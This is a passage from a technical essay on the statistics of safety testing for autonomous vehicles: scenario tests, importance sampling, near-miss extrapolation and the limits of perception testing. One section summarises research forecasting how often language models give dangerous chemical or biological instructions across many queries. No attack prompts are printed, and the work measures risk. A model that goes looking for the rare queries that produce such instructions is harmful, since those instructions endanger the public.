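q · Π (1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ

where Π means that the terms for all the kinds are multiplied together. For a fair comparison, both approaches get the same total number of tests.

If a fault is equally easy to find in every kind of scenario, scenario-based testing does better than random testing whenever one of its tests is more likely to reveal the fault than a random scenario is. This is why testers choose difficult cases. The comparison depends on frequency if the fault occurs in only one of n kinds of scenario, testers divide their effort equally among the kinds, and a test of the faulty kind is no harder than a real encounter of that kind. Scenario-based testing then does better if the faulty kind makes up much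 less than 1/n of real operation, and worse if it makes up much more.

To put numbers on this, suppose testers divide encounters with stop signs, the earlier example, into 100 kinds and run ten tests of each, for 1,000 tests in total. In every row below, the fault makes the car fail in one in 2,000 encounters.

| Where the fault lies | Share of real encounters | Chance that 1,000 random encounters miss it | Chance that the scenario tests miss it |
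|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-held signs, which are on the list | 0.1% | 61% | 0.1% |
| Fixed signs that nobody is touching | 99% | 61% | 99.5% |
| Hand-held signs, which are not on the list | 0.1% | 61% | 100% |

If hand-held signs are on the list, ten tests will almost certainly expose a fault that appears in half of such encounters. Ten tests of ordinary signs would probably miss a fault that affects one in 2,000 of them, and the other 990 tests would cover kinds that do not have the fault. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better. The last row goes beyond their model, which assumes that the kinds together cover the whole ODD. In an open world they may not, and a random encounter can then reveal a fault that the scenario tests cannot find.

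The number of faults found is also a poor guide to how much safer the system has become. Zhao and colleagues warn that most of these faults may be like Adams's 5,000-year bugs, which each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. If so, removing them may reduce risk less than removing a few common ones.

### Fifty-two accidents, four of them distinct

Many research tools search automatically for scenarios in which the car crashes. One of them, DoppelTest, generates traffic in which every car runs the driving software under test. Li and colleagues re-analysed 330 scenarios it generated, of which 52 ended in accidents. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that only four of the 52 were distinct. The other 48 repeated the same four situations and differed only in objects that didn't affect how the car should drive, such as a distant vehicle.

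A failure rate of 16%, calculated from 52 accidents in 330 scenarios, would not apply to real roads, because the tool was searching for accidents and found some of them many times. Redundant scenarios inflate the count of successes too. If a car passed 10,000 scenarios that amounted to 20 different situations, we would still know little about how it would handle a twenty-first.

Removing duplicates requires a rule for deciding when two accidents are the same, and researchers choose different ones. *scenoRITA* (2021) groups collisions by eight features recorded at the moment of impact. *Dynasto* (2026) compares recorded movements and treats two failures as duplicates if the difference between them is below a threshold. Its developers set that threshold using about 100 scenarios they had sorted by hand. Under this kind of rule, two vehicles that cut in at slightly different sideways distances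 can still count as two failures. Cavaleri and colleagues compare the point, speed and angle of impact. In their own run of DoppelTest on Apollo, this reduced 30 collisions to four. The match with the earlier four is a coincidence, because the runs and the rules were different.

The scripted traffic, rather than the tested car, is at fault in some of the accidents. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* collects several counts of such accidents.

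| How researchers generated the accidents | Accidents | Caused by the scripted traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting positions, other vehicles at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 |
| AV-Fuzzer, a search tool | 192 | 151 |
| DriveFuzz, a search tool | 31 | 10 |

If a scripted vehicle swerves into the car's path too late for any driver to react, testers learn nothing about the driving software from the collision. DoppelTest largely avoids this problem because none of its vehicles follows a script and all start from rest.

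### What coverage tools are checked against

Recent tools make coverage quicker to measure and less dependent on arbitrary intervals. *SCOUT* lists several, including PhysCov, which uses a vehicle's motion and sensor readings to work out the area it could affect, and GUARD, which uses a statistical model to divide the parameters without fixed intervals.

SCOUT identifies which types of conflict appear in recorded driving, using a list from SHRP2, a large American study that put instruments in ordinary people's cars. Its developers took 90,000 scenes, each 5 to 15 seconds long, from a fleet operated by the company Nuro, and looked for 68 of the study's 95 conflict types. They fine-tuned a large vision-language model, which processes images and text, on part of a set of 10,000 labelled scenes, and used it to label the other 80,000. They then trained a much smaller network to reproduce those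 labels from data that the car's perception software had already computed. The small network takes about 7 seconds per scene, compared with 69 seconds for the large model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person.

On 2,000 test scenes, the small network had an average F1 score of 0.80, and the large model had 0.84. F1 combines the share of reported conflicts that are real with the share of real conflicts that are reported, and 1 is perfect. The comparison labels came mostly from an automated program that experts had designed, although *SCOUT* treats them as human judgements. The results therefore show that the network mostly agrees with another labelling program about which conflicts a scene contains. The researchers did not compare coverage with crashes or failures, so the results do not show that a car with higher coverage crashes less often. The network also cannot report a conflict that is not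 on the list. Most of the 27 types that the developers left out involve a single vehicle leaving the road or hitting something ahead of it.

Cavaleri and colleagues come closer to such a comparison. Their tool, EVITA, searches for scenarios in which automated cars react to one another in as many ways as possible. It assigns each reaction to a cell in a grid according to how far the car's planned path moved forwards, backwards or sideways. Coverage is the number of cells filled, which depends partly on cell size, since a finer grid separates reactions that would share a cell in a coarser one. On motorways and suburban roads, EVITA filled more cells than DoppelTest and found a greater variety of collisions. The researchers conclude from this that more diverse interactions go with more diverse collisions.

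Their urban test with Apollo fits that conclusion less well. DoppelTest filled slightly more cells than EVITA but found 4 distinct collisions, compared with EVITA's 14. Under the condition Li and colleagues set, test sets with nearly equal coverage should produce similar results. A result from one street layout is not enough to reject the measure, but it is a reason to ask for this kind of comparison before treating any coverage score as a sign of safety.

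### The case for scenario tests

Scenario tests can find serious faults before anyone is at risk. Li and colleagues calculated the most difficult situations that a car should still be able to handle, such as crossing a junction with just enough time before another vehicle arrives. Because a safe response always existed, any collision counted as a real failure. They found major defects in all four open autopilots they tested, including accidents and breaches of traffic rules. Random simulation would have had trouble finding these defects, because they appear only when speeds and positions are finely matched. Similarly, the car that never slows down would get through seven out of eight random merges but would fail the first test in which both vehicles were due at the merging point together.

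*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* uses this point to object to relying on mileage. A car that drives through a green light has passed, but it would also have passed if it ignored traffic lights. The paper therefore argues that the number of conflicts a car has faced, and how they ended, matters more than the distance between incidents. This is a fair criticism of using miles to find faults, but a weaker one of using them to estimate an incident rate, because uneventful driving is also part of real operation.

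A list is also useful for testing known hazards. A rare feature may hardly come up in random tests, even in simulation. The Carla simulator has only two roundabouts across its ten built-in maps, so testers who want to check roundabouts have to choose them deliberately. Testers can also build scenarios from accident reports, and *SoVAR* identified five types of safety violation in Apollo this way. After a failure on the road, developers can add the situation to the list and run it again with every software update. Such tests can show that an old fault has returned long before the new version has driven enough miles to reveal it.

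A list also makes claims easier to check. A regulator can examine the claim that "the car stops for school buses with their stop arms extended, at these speeds and in this weather", and an independent laboratory can try to refute it by finding a single reproducible failure. Outsiders can also see what is missing from a published list and propose additions, which they can't do with a mileage total. Standards such as ISO 21448 provide a framework for this kind of assessment.

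Coverage can have a definite meaning for simple conflicts. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a merge or crossing with four numbers: the car's speed, its distance from the conflict point, and the distances of an approaching vehicle and a vehicle ahead. If an autopilot that passes the hardest case also passes every easier one, and behaves consistently throughout a manoeuvre, a few tests at the limit can cover a large region of cases, and testers can calculate its size. None of the eight autopilots met both conditions. The researchers recommend designing autopilots to meet them, but find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee this for an end-to-end network.

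Scenario tests can also contribute to a claim about a rate if the testers keep track of probabilities. Zhao and colleagues note that an assessor can put the results for separate kinds of scenario into their weighted sum for θ. Within each kind, testers can choose difficult cases more often than they occur on the road, if they know by how much and correct for it.

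## Making rare failures frequent in simulation, and extrapolating to them

A simulator makes it practical to over-represent difficult cases and correct for it afterwards, because the testers control how often everything happens in it.

The simplest way to use a simulator is to copy the road. Testers draw scenarios at random from the operational profile, run the car through each one and count the failures. If the car fails with probability θ per scenario, they expect nθ failures in n runs, and chance makes that count vary by about √(nθ). The relative error of the estimated rate is therefore about

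1 / √(nθ)

Estimating θ with an error of 10% takes 100 failures, and if θ is 10⁻⁸, 100 failures take 10¹⁰ runs. At one run a second, a computer would need 317 years. At the 76 to 92 seconds per scenario that Cavaleri and colleagues needed for Apollo, it would need 24,000 to 29,000 years. Ten thousand computers could do the work in under three years, but they would have to repeat it for each new version of the software.

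### Importance sampling

Nearly all of those runs are uneventful. Importance sampling replaces the real distribution of scenarios, p(x), with another distribution, q(x), in which danger is more common. With I(x) again equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the failure probability is

θ = Σ I(x) · p(x) = Σ I(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · q(x)

The second sum is the average of I(x) · p(x)/q(x) over scenarios drawn from q. Testers can therefore draw n scenarios from q and estimate θ as

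(1/n) · Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Each failure counts as p/q of a failure. If the simulator makes a scenario 500 times as common as it is on the road, a failure in that scenario counts as 1/500.

Take the stop signs again. Workers hold 0.1% of the signs the car meets, and the car fails at half of those, so θ is about 0.0005. Suppose the testers set the simulator to show a hand-held sign in half of all encounters. Each failure at one then has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. In 1,000 runs the car meets about 500 hand-held signs and fails at about 250, which gives an estimate of

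250 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0005

The relative error is about 5.5%. Plain simulation would need about 670,000 runs to do as well.

The runs with fixed signs have a weight of about 2, because fixed signs appear half as often in the simulator as on the road. The car fails at one fixed sign in a million, so the chance that the 500 runs include such a failure is roughly 1 in 2,000. One such failure would raise the estimate fivefold, to 0.0025. The estimate is right on average, but a single set of tests can be far off if failures occur in scenarios that q samples too rarely. More often, those failures don't turn up at all, and the estimate is too low. The ideal q would contain only failures, in their true proportions. Every weight would then equal θ and one run would be enough, but building that q requires already knowing θ.

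The gain increases as failures become rarer. Suppose a crash happens only if a nearby driver makes four unusual moves in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 100, so the probability of a crash is 10⁻⁸. If the simulated driver instead makes each move with a probability of one half, one run in 16 ends in a crash. Each crash is given a weight of (0.01/0.5)⁴, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, and multiplying this by the one-in-16 crash rate recovers the original probability of 10⁻⁸. Reaching 10% precision takes about 1,500 runs this way, compared with 10¹⁰ with the original probabilities.

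### Climbing towards failure

Subset simulation also estimates a probability, but testers don't have to choose q in advance. They need a measure of how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest gap between the car and anything else. They run 1,000 ordinary scenarios, keep the 100 with the smallest gaps, and make 900 new ones by altering those slightly, under rules that preserve the natural proportions and reject any scenario with a larger gap than those 100 had. They keep the worst 100 of this new thousand and repeat the process. Each stage reaches events a tenth as probable as the last, so a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁸ can be estimated in eight stages and about 7,300 runs. The error accumulates from stage to stage to at least about 27%, and in practice it is larger because the altered runs resemble the ones they came from.

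Adaptive stress testing finds failures but does not estimate how often they occur. A reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error from rewards, controls the other vehicles, the pedestrians or the noise in the car's sensors. It is rewarded for causing a failure and penalized for each unlikely disturbance it introduces, so it tends towards the most likely chain of events that ends in a crash. This helps developers decide what to fix first. But once the program finds such a chain, it keeps repeating it, so the share of runs that end in failure reflects how well the program searches rather than the car's failure rate.

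### The curse of rarity

Importance sampling worked on the four unusual moves because the testers knew which moves mattered. Suppose instead that a driver could make such a move at 100 moments in the trip, and that the crash depends on only four of them. Testers who don't know which four might raise the probability of the move to one half at all 100. The weight of each run is then a product of 100 ratios, 96 of which have nothing to do with the crash, and it varies so much that 10% precision would take about 2 × 10³¹ runs, far more than plain simulation would need.

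This is an example of the curse of dimensionality, the rapid growth in difficulty as the number of variables rises. In a 2022 draft of their paper, Liu and Feng say it is why most tests based on importance sampling cover only short stretches of driving with few other vehicles. The published version, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), concentrates on a second difficulty that compounds the first: dangerous events are so rare that most driving data contain very little information about them.

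Liu and Feng state the problem mathematically for neural network training. At each step, a program averages over a batch of examples to work out how to adjust the network. Suppose dangerous events make up a share 10⁻ʳ of the examples, and the adjustments from all the other examples cancel out on average. They prove that including those other examples multiplies the variance of the average by at least 10ʳ, which is a million if one example in a million is dangerous. The proof assumes that uneventful examples produce adjustments about as large as dangerous ones do, which they expect to hold mainly at the start of training. Leaving out the uneventful examples removes noise but doesn't give developers any more dangerous events. The difficulty also grows as the car improves, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous events to learn from.

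Liu and Feng complain that people talk about the "long-tail challenge" without defining it, and argue that it does not essentially matter whether the distribution has a long tail. They are right about measuring a failure rate by plain simulation. Koopman's two worlds, with 100 and 100,000 kinds of surprise, have the same total rate θ, and the formula 1/√(nθ) depends on nothing else about them, so both need the same number of runs. But the shape of the distribution matters a great deal for repair, because the mileage that exposes most of the 100 kinds exposes hardly any of the 100,000. It also matters for building a q, because a team could make 100 known kinds of surprise more frequent by hand, but would first have to discover most of the 100,000.

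### Traffic trained to be dangerous

Feng, Sun and colleagues reported a way around the curses of rarity and dimensionality in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). The other vehicles in their simulator normally behave like vehicles in recorded traffic. Every tenth of a second, the simulator selects a left lane change, a right lane change or one of 31 accelerations for each vehicle. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that a selected vehicle will make a dangerous manoeuvre instead. The simulated probabilities differ from the natural ones only at those moments, so the weight of a run is the product of only a few ratios.

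To train the network, the researchers deleted the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They first tried this on a simpler task, in which the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible. The network learned the task with 99.3% of the time steps removed, whereas the same learning method made no progress with all the data. For the main task, they rewarded the network for reducing the variance of the estimated crash rate instead of for causing crashes.

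The study counted how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence. In plain simulation, that requires about 30 crashes.

| Setting | Tests in plain simulation | Tests with trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 metres per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
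| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The real car was a Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, and the traffic around it was simulated. These runs tested the car's decisions and physical handling, but not whether its sensors would detect real vehicles.

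To check for bias, Feng and colleagues compared 3.15 million runs with trained traffic against 234 million plain runs on the two-lane motorway. The trained traffic caused a crash in 0.32% of runs, about 20,000 times the natural rate. After weighting, the crash rate, crash types and impact speeds matched those from plain simulation within the precision of the test. But the natural rate implies only about 37 crashes in the plain runs, too few to compare separate types closely. The check also relied entirely on their own simulator and included no crashes from real roads.

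In one failed attempt, they tried a different training scheme. The traffic caused more and more crashes as training went on, which looked like progress, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low. They could see the error because they had the result of plain simulation to compare it with. For a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁸ or less, that comparison would take too much computation for almost anyone to run.

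Later work tries to guarantee a result even when q is poor. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a method that Dietrich and colleagues published in 2026. They use a statistical model to guess, from a limited number of runs, where safe conditions end and unsafe ones begin. A share α of the tests then comes from a distribution g concentrated on the suspected danger, and the rest comes from ordinary operation:

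q(x) = α · g(x) + (1 − α) · p(x)

With this mixture, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). If α is 0.9, the limit is 10, so a single unexpected failure can have only a limited effect on the estimate. The researchers also calculate an upper bound on the failure probability at a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%, which suits a safety argument better than a best estimate. In simulated tests of a cruise control and a drone holding its height, these bounds were tighter than those from plain simulation. But if a danger is missing from the statistical model, only the ordinary tests can find it. When α is 0.9, those are a tenth of the total, so finding the danger takes ten times as long as with plain simulation.

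### What the simulator leaves out

Importance sampling is unbiased only if q(x) is above zero for every possible scenario in which the car can fail. Testers can meet this condition for any scenario their simulator can produce. But if the simulator has no hand-held signs, those signs contribute zero to the estimate whatever q is. The estimated failure rate in the stop-sign example would then be about one in a million encounters, when the true rate is one in 2,000. More runs would narrow the confidence interval without correcting this error.

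Feng and colleagues cite a scheme that divides a driving scene into six layers, and say their study deals mainly with two, the road layout and the moving objects. They suggest adding the other layers, which include weather, road signs and temporary changes such as roadworks, by collecting more data on natural driving. That could work for rain but is less promising for things nobody has recorded.

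Errors in p(x) cause errors in the estimated crash probability. If drivers make each of the four unusual moves twice as often as the simulator assumes, the crash is 16 times as likely as the estimate. The moves may also be connected, since a drunk driver is likely to make several bad moves in succession. Feng and colleagues calculate the probability of each move from the current positions and speeds alone, so their estimate doesn't account for this connection.

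Unrealistic simulated sensors distort I(x), the record of which scenarios the car fails. If low sun never dazzles the simulated camera, the car will pass scenarios that it would fail on the road. It may also fail scenarios that it would pass on the road, because the simulated images differ from real ones.

Zhao and colleagues split the difference between a simulated and a real estimate into three parts. With s for the simulator, r for the road and a hat for an estimate, the difference is

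(θ̂ˢ − θˢ) + (θˢ − θʳ) + (θʳ − θ̂ʳ)

More simulated runs shrink the first part, and more driving shrinks the last. The middle part is the simulator's bias, which stays the same until somebody improves the simulator.

They illustrate this with the hypothetical car that had 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%. The simulator produces 45 near misses in 2,000 runs, or 2.25%. The testers want 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, but they have only 83%. Doubling the simulated runs raises this to 91%. After they improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs and meets the 95% requirement. Another 50,000 runs then put the simulated rate between 2.69% and 2.98%, but they don't narrow the range for the road rate, which the road data still put anywhere from about 1.8% to 5.0%. The road estimate of 3.4% is outside the simulator's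 interval.

A comparison like this provides almost no evidence about very rare failures such as fatal crashes, because 500 road scenarios will almost certainly include no fatal crash, and neither will 500 runs in a simulator whose death rate is a thousand times too low. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that testers also need evidence about the simulator's physical models and how well it was developed. Checking the simulated death rate directly would require driving as many real miles as the simulator was meant to replace.

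### Simulated crashes against recorded ones

Some researchers have compared simulated crashes with police records for human drivers, who crash often enough for the comparison to be possible. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) reports 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km in simulated traffic at one roundabout, compared with 1.21 in real traffic. The types and severity of the crashes also matched. However, real drivers crashed at this roundabout about 100 times as often per kilometre as the average American driver does, so the researchers had far more crashes to compare than most roads would provide.

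A study from the University of Leeds was less successful with simulated crashes. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, simulated the morning peak hour five times at each of five junctions with traffic lights. They used two models of human driving. One follows fixed rules, and the other is a neural network that its developers trained on over 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. The researchers compared the results with the crashes police recorded at the junctions from 2021 to 2023.

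The number of crashes in the learned model's simulations was a poor estimate of the real number. At a junction with two crashes a year, five hours of traffic should contain about 0.001 crashes, so a single crash in a five-hour simulation would be nearly a thousand times too many. But the model's near misses seemed realistic, and the crash rates extrapolated from them agreed with police records. The rule-based model's near misses did not allow any meaningful prediction. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because they had not adjusted that model to the junctions they studied.

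### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with events beyond the range of the data. Hydrologists and financial analysts use it, and road-safety researchers use it to estimate crashes from near misses. They commonly measure danger by time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed its speed or direction. For each encounter they record the lowest value, and a value of zero means a crash.

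They keep only the encounters that fall below a threshold of u seconds and fit a curve to them. If the threshold is low enough, the theory predicts that the results will follow a generalised Pareto distribution for a wide range of underlying processes. The probability that an encounter goes at least y seconds below the threshold is then

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how far below the threshold encounters typically go, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the more extreme ones thin out. Since a crash lies u seconds below the threshold, the probability that an encounter below the threshold becomes a crash is

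R = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Multiplying R by the number of such encounters in a year gives the predicted number of crashes, without any crash data at all.

The prediction is extremely sensitive to ξ. Suppose a junction has 1,000 encounters a year below a threshold of 2 seconds, and σ is 0.25 seconds.

| Shape ξ | Probability that an encounter becomes a crash | Predicted crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0028 | 2.8 a year |
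| 0 (where the formula becomes e^(−u/σ)) | 0.00034 | 1 in 3 years |
| −0.1 | 0.0000001 | 1 in 10,000 years |

With 100 encounters to fit, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so researchers could hardly use the data to tell a dangerous junction from one where a crash will never happen. They also have to choose the threshold. A high threshold includes ordinary driving that doesn't follow the formula, while a low one leaves few encounters to fit.

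An early test of the approach, *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (Songchitruksa and Tarko, 2006), observed traffic for eight hours to predict right-angle collisions at twelve junctions with traffic lights. Its predictions fell within the confidence intervals from the crash records at seven of the twelve. If those were 95% intervals, perfect predictions would have done so at eleven or twelve. The eight hours gave very uncertain estimates. Songchitruksa and Tarko calculated that three to six weeks of observation would be as informative as four years of crash counts, if the method is right. According to a review in *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting*, a later study of freeway lane changes found relatively large errors but still concluded that crashes can be estimated from near misses.

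Agreement with the crash records is also a lenient test, because the records are sparse. If police recorded four crashes at a junction in three years, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.4 to 3.4 a year. A prediction could be several times too high or too low and still agree with the records. The success in Leeds is therefore encouraging evidence that the method is plausible, but it comes from only five junctions, all with human drivers. Nobody can yet run the same check on deaths caused by driverless cars.

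### Forecasting rare answers from language models

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to language models, programs that write text in reply to a query. Developers may test hundreds or thousands of queries before release, but users send billions a day. If every test answer is harmless, simply counting harmful answers gives developers nothing to extrapolate from.

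The researchers therefore estimate an elicitation probability for each query, which is the chance that a fresh answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. A query that nearly always gets a refusal may still produce dangerous instructions once in a million attempts. This probability serves the same purpose as the time to collision in a near miss. They convert each probability p to a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

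and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

where ψ is the score that one query in n exceeds. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst query in a much larger set. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the line implies that it will do so again with every tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 should then succeed about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

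Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 would score. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores rather than only the highest, was too low 72% of the time. The better method's average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. For much of this work, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence because that takes little compute, but this measure leaves out the many other ways a model can word the same instructions.

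The forecasts were for deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect them to work for even larger deployments, which would be too expensive to check. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Real users may find new uses for a model, and attackers change their methods when the old ones fail, so the worst real query may fall outside the distribution that the developers tested.

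### Failures without near misses

All this extrapolation assumes that crashes are the far end of the same process that produces near misses. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) states this assumption explicitly, placing conflicts and collisions on one spectrum. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) adds that the process must be smooth enough to extend to unobserved levels. The assumption is plausible for human drivers who misjudge a gap, because many more of them brake just in time than brake too late.

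A car that mistakes a stop sign held by a road worker for a fixed one may stop briefly and then drive into the roadworks. Sometimes the lane ahead will be empty and the car will have only a near miss. But these near misses happen only when the car misreads a sign, which is rare. The thousands of near misses in the log come from ordinary braking and merging, so a curve fitted to them predicts only the crashes that braking and merging cause. If those crashes cause one death per billion miles and misread signs cause one per 100 million, the actual death rate will be eleven times the forecast, even if the curve fits perfectly.

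Subset simulation has the same weakness, because it approaches failure through a series of near misses, each closer to failure than the last. Both methods also need a measure that reliably rises as the system gets closer to failure. Some autopilots are too erratic for that. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* found that they can pass a harder test and fail an easier one.

Testers can sometimes create the missing near misses by measuring something other than distance or time. They might show the car the same hand-held sign a thousand times, varying the light and angle slightly, and count how often it misreads the sign. This is close to what Jones and colleagues do with queries. The test can reveal a weakness before it causes a crash, but only for signs that somebody thought to include. Time to collision is a poor substitute here, particularly if it comes from the car's own log, because the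 log has no time to collision for a pedestrian the car never detected.

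## Why a learned perception component cannot be fully specified or tested

A car cannot brake for a pedestrian that its perception component has missed. This component turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) into a list of objects with positions and classes. Developers usually build it from deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes the rules such a network uses to recognise a person, so it is hard to specify what the network should do or to test whether it does.

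### A requirement that nobody can write in pixels

Engineers can require a braking system to reach a certain pressure within 100 milliseconds of a command, and a test program can check every response against that requirement. A requirement to detect every pedestrian can't be checked this way, because the network's input is a grid of pixel values and the test program would need a rule for deciding whether any such grid shows a pedestrian. Engineers use a trained network because they don't have that rule.

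Engineers cannot list the correct output for every image a perception component might receive. The number of possible colour images of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about 15 million digits. Engineers can describe a junction by its lanes, lights and road users, and can add weather, lighting and textures, but they cannot extend this description to individual pixels. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) lists this difficulty first among its fourteen safety concerns.

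Even when written in words, the requirement doesn't settle every case. It doesn't say whether the network should report a person behind a parked van with only one foot showing. Many datasets for training detectors contain no electric scooters, because nobody foresaw them, and Abrecht and colleagues expect that detectors will classify scooter riders as pedestrians. Whether that is an error depends on how the car uses the classification, since a scooter moves much faster than a person on foot.

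In practice, labelled data take the place of the missing specification. People mark the pedestrians in many images, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces their marks. If the images lack some kind of pedestrian, so does the specification. Labelling mistakes also become part of the specification. If the labellers overlook people in dark clothing, the network learns to overlook them, and a test labelled by the same team counts these misses as correct.

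The early detector that had trouble with people in bright yellow clothing is an example of such a gap. Koopman describes it as treating anything yellow as a road sign. In data from dry streets without roadworks, that rule and the correct one give the same answers, so nothing in training favoured the correct one. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, and it means that two networks can score the same on the available data but fail in different situations.

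### What a held-out test set supports

Developers normally keep some labelled images out of training and measure the network's error on those. If the n test images are independent random draws from the same source as the images in later use, then with confidence 1 − δ

true error ≤ measured error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

This inequality holds for any network, however opaque, as long as the developers have not used the test images to adjust it. With a million images and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.12 percentage points. If the network makes no errors on them, the zero-failure bound gives a tighter limit of about three errors per million images.

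As with test miles, the guarantee applies only to images drawn the same way as the test images. A million test images from the same dry streets would not have exposed the fault with yellow clothing. If 2% of pedestrians wear yellow in wet weather and the detector misses half of them, its miss rate rises by one percentage point, about eight times the margin.

Independence is even harder to achieve, because test images usually come from video. Suppose a test set has 1 million frames from 1,000 drives, with 1,000 frames from each. Successive frames show nearly the same street, the same people and the same light, so an error in one frame makes errors in the others more likely. If ρ is the correlation between errors in two frames of the same drive, and m is the number of frames per drive, the test set is worth about

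n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent frames. The table shows what this does to the precision of a measured error rate of 1%.

| Correlation within a drive (ρ) | Equivalent independent frames | 95% interval around 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | ± 0.02 percentage points |
| 0.01 | 91,000 | ± 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 9,900 | ± 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | ± 0.44 |
| 1 | 1,000 | ± 0.62 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice in a small sample, removes 99% of the apparent evidence. For rare conditions, the loss is greater than the table shows. If one drive in 1,000 takes place in thick fog, the test set has a 37% chance of containing no fog. A million frames, each from a separate drive, would include about 1,000 foggy ones.

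Splitting video frames at random between training and testing can also make the measured error too low, because nearly identical frames from the same drive end up on both sides and the test partly measures memory. Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, avoids this by assigning each city entirely to either training or testing. A subtler problem arises when developers score many versions on the same test set and keep the best, because some versions do well there by luck. Abrecht and colleagues cite research showing that this need not lead developers to choose the wrong network but can still make the measured performance unreliable.

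Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons, the small computing units it consists of, that at least one test input has activated above some threshold. It is adapted from counting the lines of code that tests have run, and is meant to measure how thoroughly tests exercise the network itself.

A test set can reach full neuron coverage and still miss the fault with yellow clothing. An image of a yellow sign can activate the neurons that respond to yellow, and an image of someone in a grey coat can activate those that respond to a human shape. Together the two images cover both groups, although neither shows a person in yellow. Adding an image of a person in a yellow coat would expose the fault without raising the score. Li and colleagues set the condition for scenario coverage that two test sets with equal coverage should give about the same result, and neuron coverage fails that condition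 in this example. Counting combinations of active neurons would be stricter, but 100 neurons that are either on or off already have about 10³⁰ combinations. The example doesn't show how closely neuron coverage tracks failures in real networks. A developer who cites it as evidence of safety would need experiments in which test sets with higher coverage exposed more failures than equally large sets with lower coverage.

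### From errors per frame to danger per mile

Even an exact error rate per frame would not give the risk per mile. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 1% of frames, and a car approaching someone in its path has three seconds to detect them, which is 30 frames at ten frames a second. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing that person in all 30 frames is 0.01³⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁰. But if a detector with the same error rate per frame always detects 99% of pedestrians and never detects the other 1%, the chance is one in 100. A car that has a pedestrian in its path once every 1,000 miles would then fail to detect one every 100,000 miles on average.

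Real detectors make both kinds of error. Abrecht and colleagues describe objects that are detected only sporadically in a short video, although almost nothing in the picture changes. Software that tracks objects from frame to frame can fill in some of these missed detections, but it can do little about a detector that misreads yellow coats, because the coat is yellow in every frame.

Missing a pedestrian ten metres ahead is much more dangerous than missing one at the far end of the street, and mistaking a person for road surface is much more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck. Average scores usually count all these errors equally. They can overstate performance if the test set has too many large, unobstructed objects, or understate it if most of the misses are far away. A correct detection that arrives too late has the same effect as a miss, but an accuracy score computed from stored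 images does not include the delay.

Abrecht and colleagues recommend the work of Lyssenko and colleagues, who built a test set from encounters in which the pedestrian was relevant to the car and measured how stable the detections were over consecutive frames. This is much closer to what an assessor needs. To convert the result into a rate per mile, the assessor would still have to know how often such encounters occur and what the rest of the car does after a missed detection.

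The rest of the driving system can compensate for a perception error or fail to act on a correct detection. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) reports examples of both in the Carla simulator. One driving model, TransFuser++, correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to continue at full speed, and crashed into it. In another test, it misjudged which way a badly parked car was facing but still sometimes steered safely round it.

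### Searching for conditions that nobody listed

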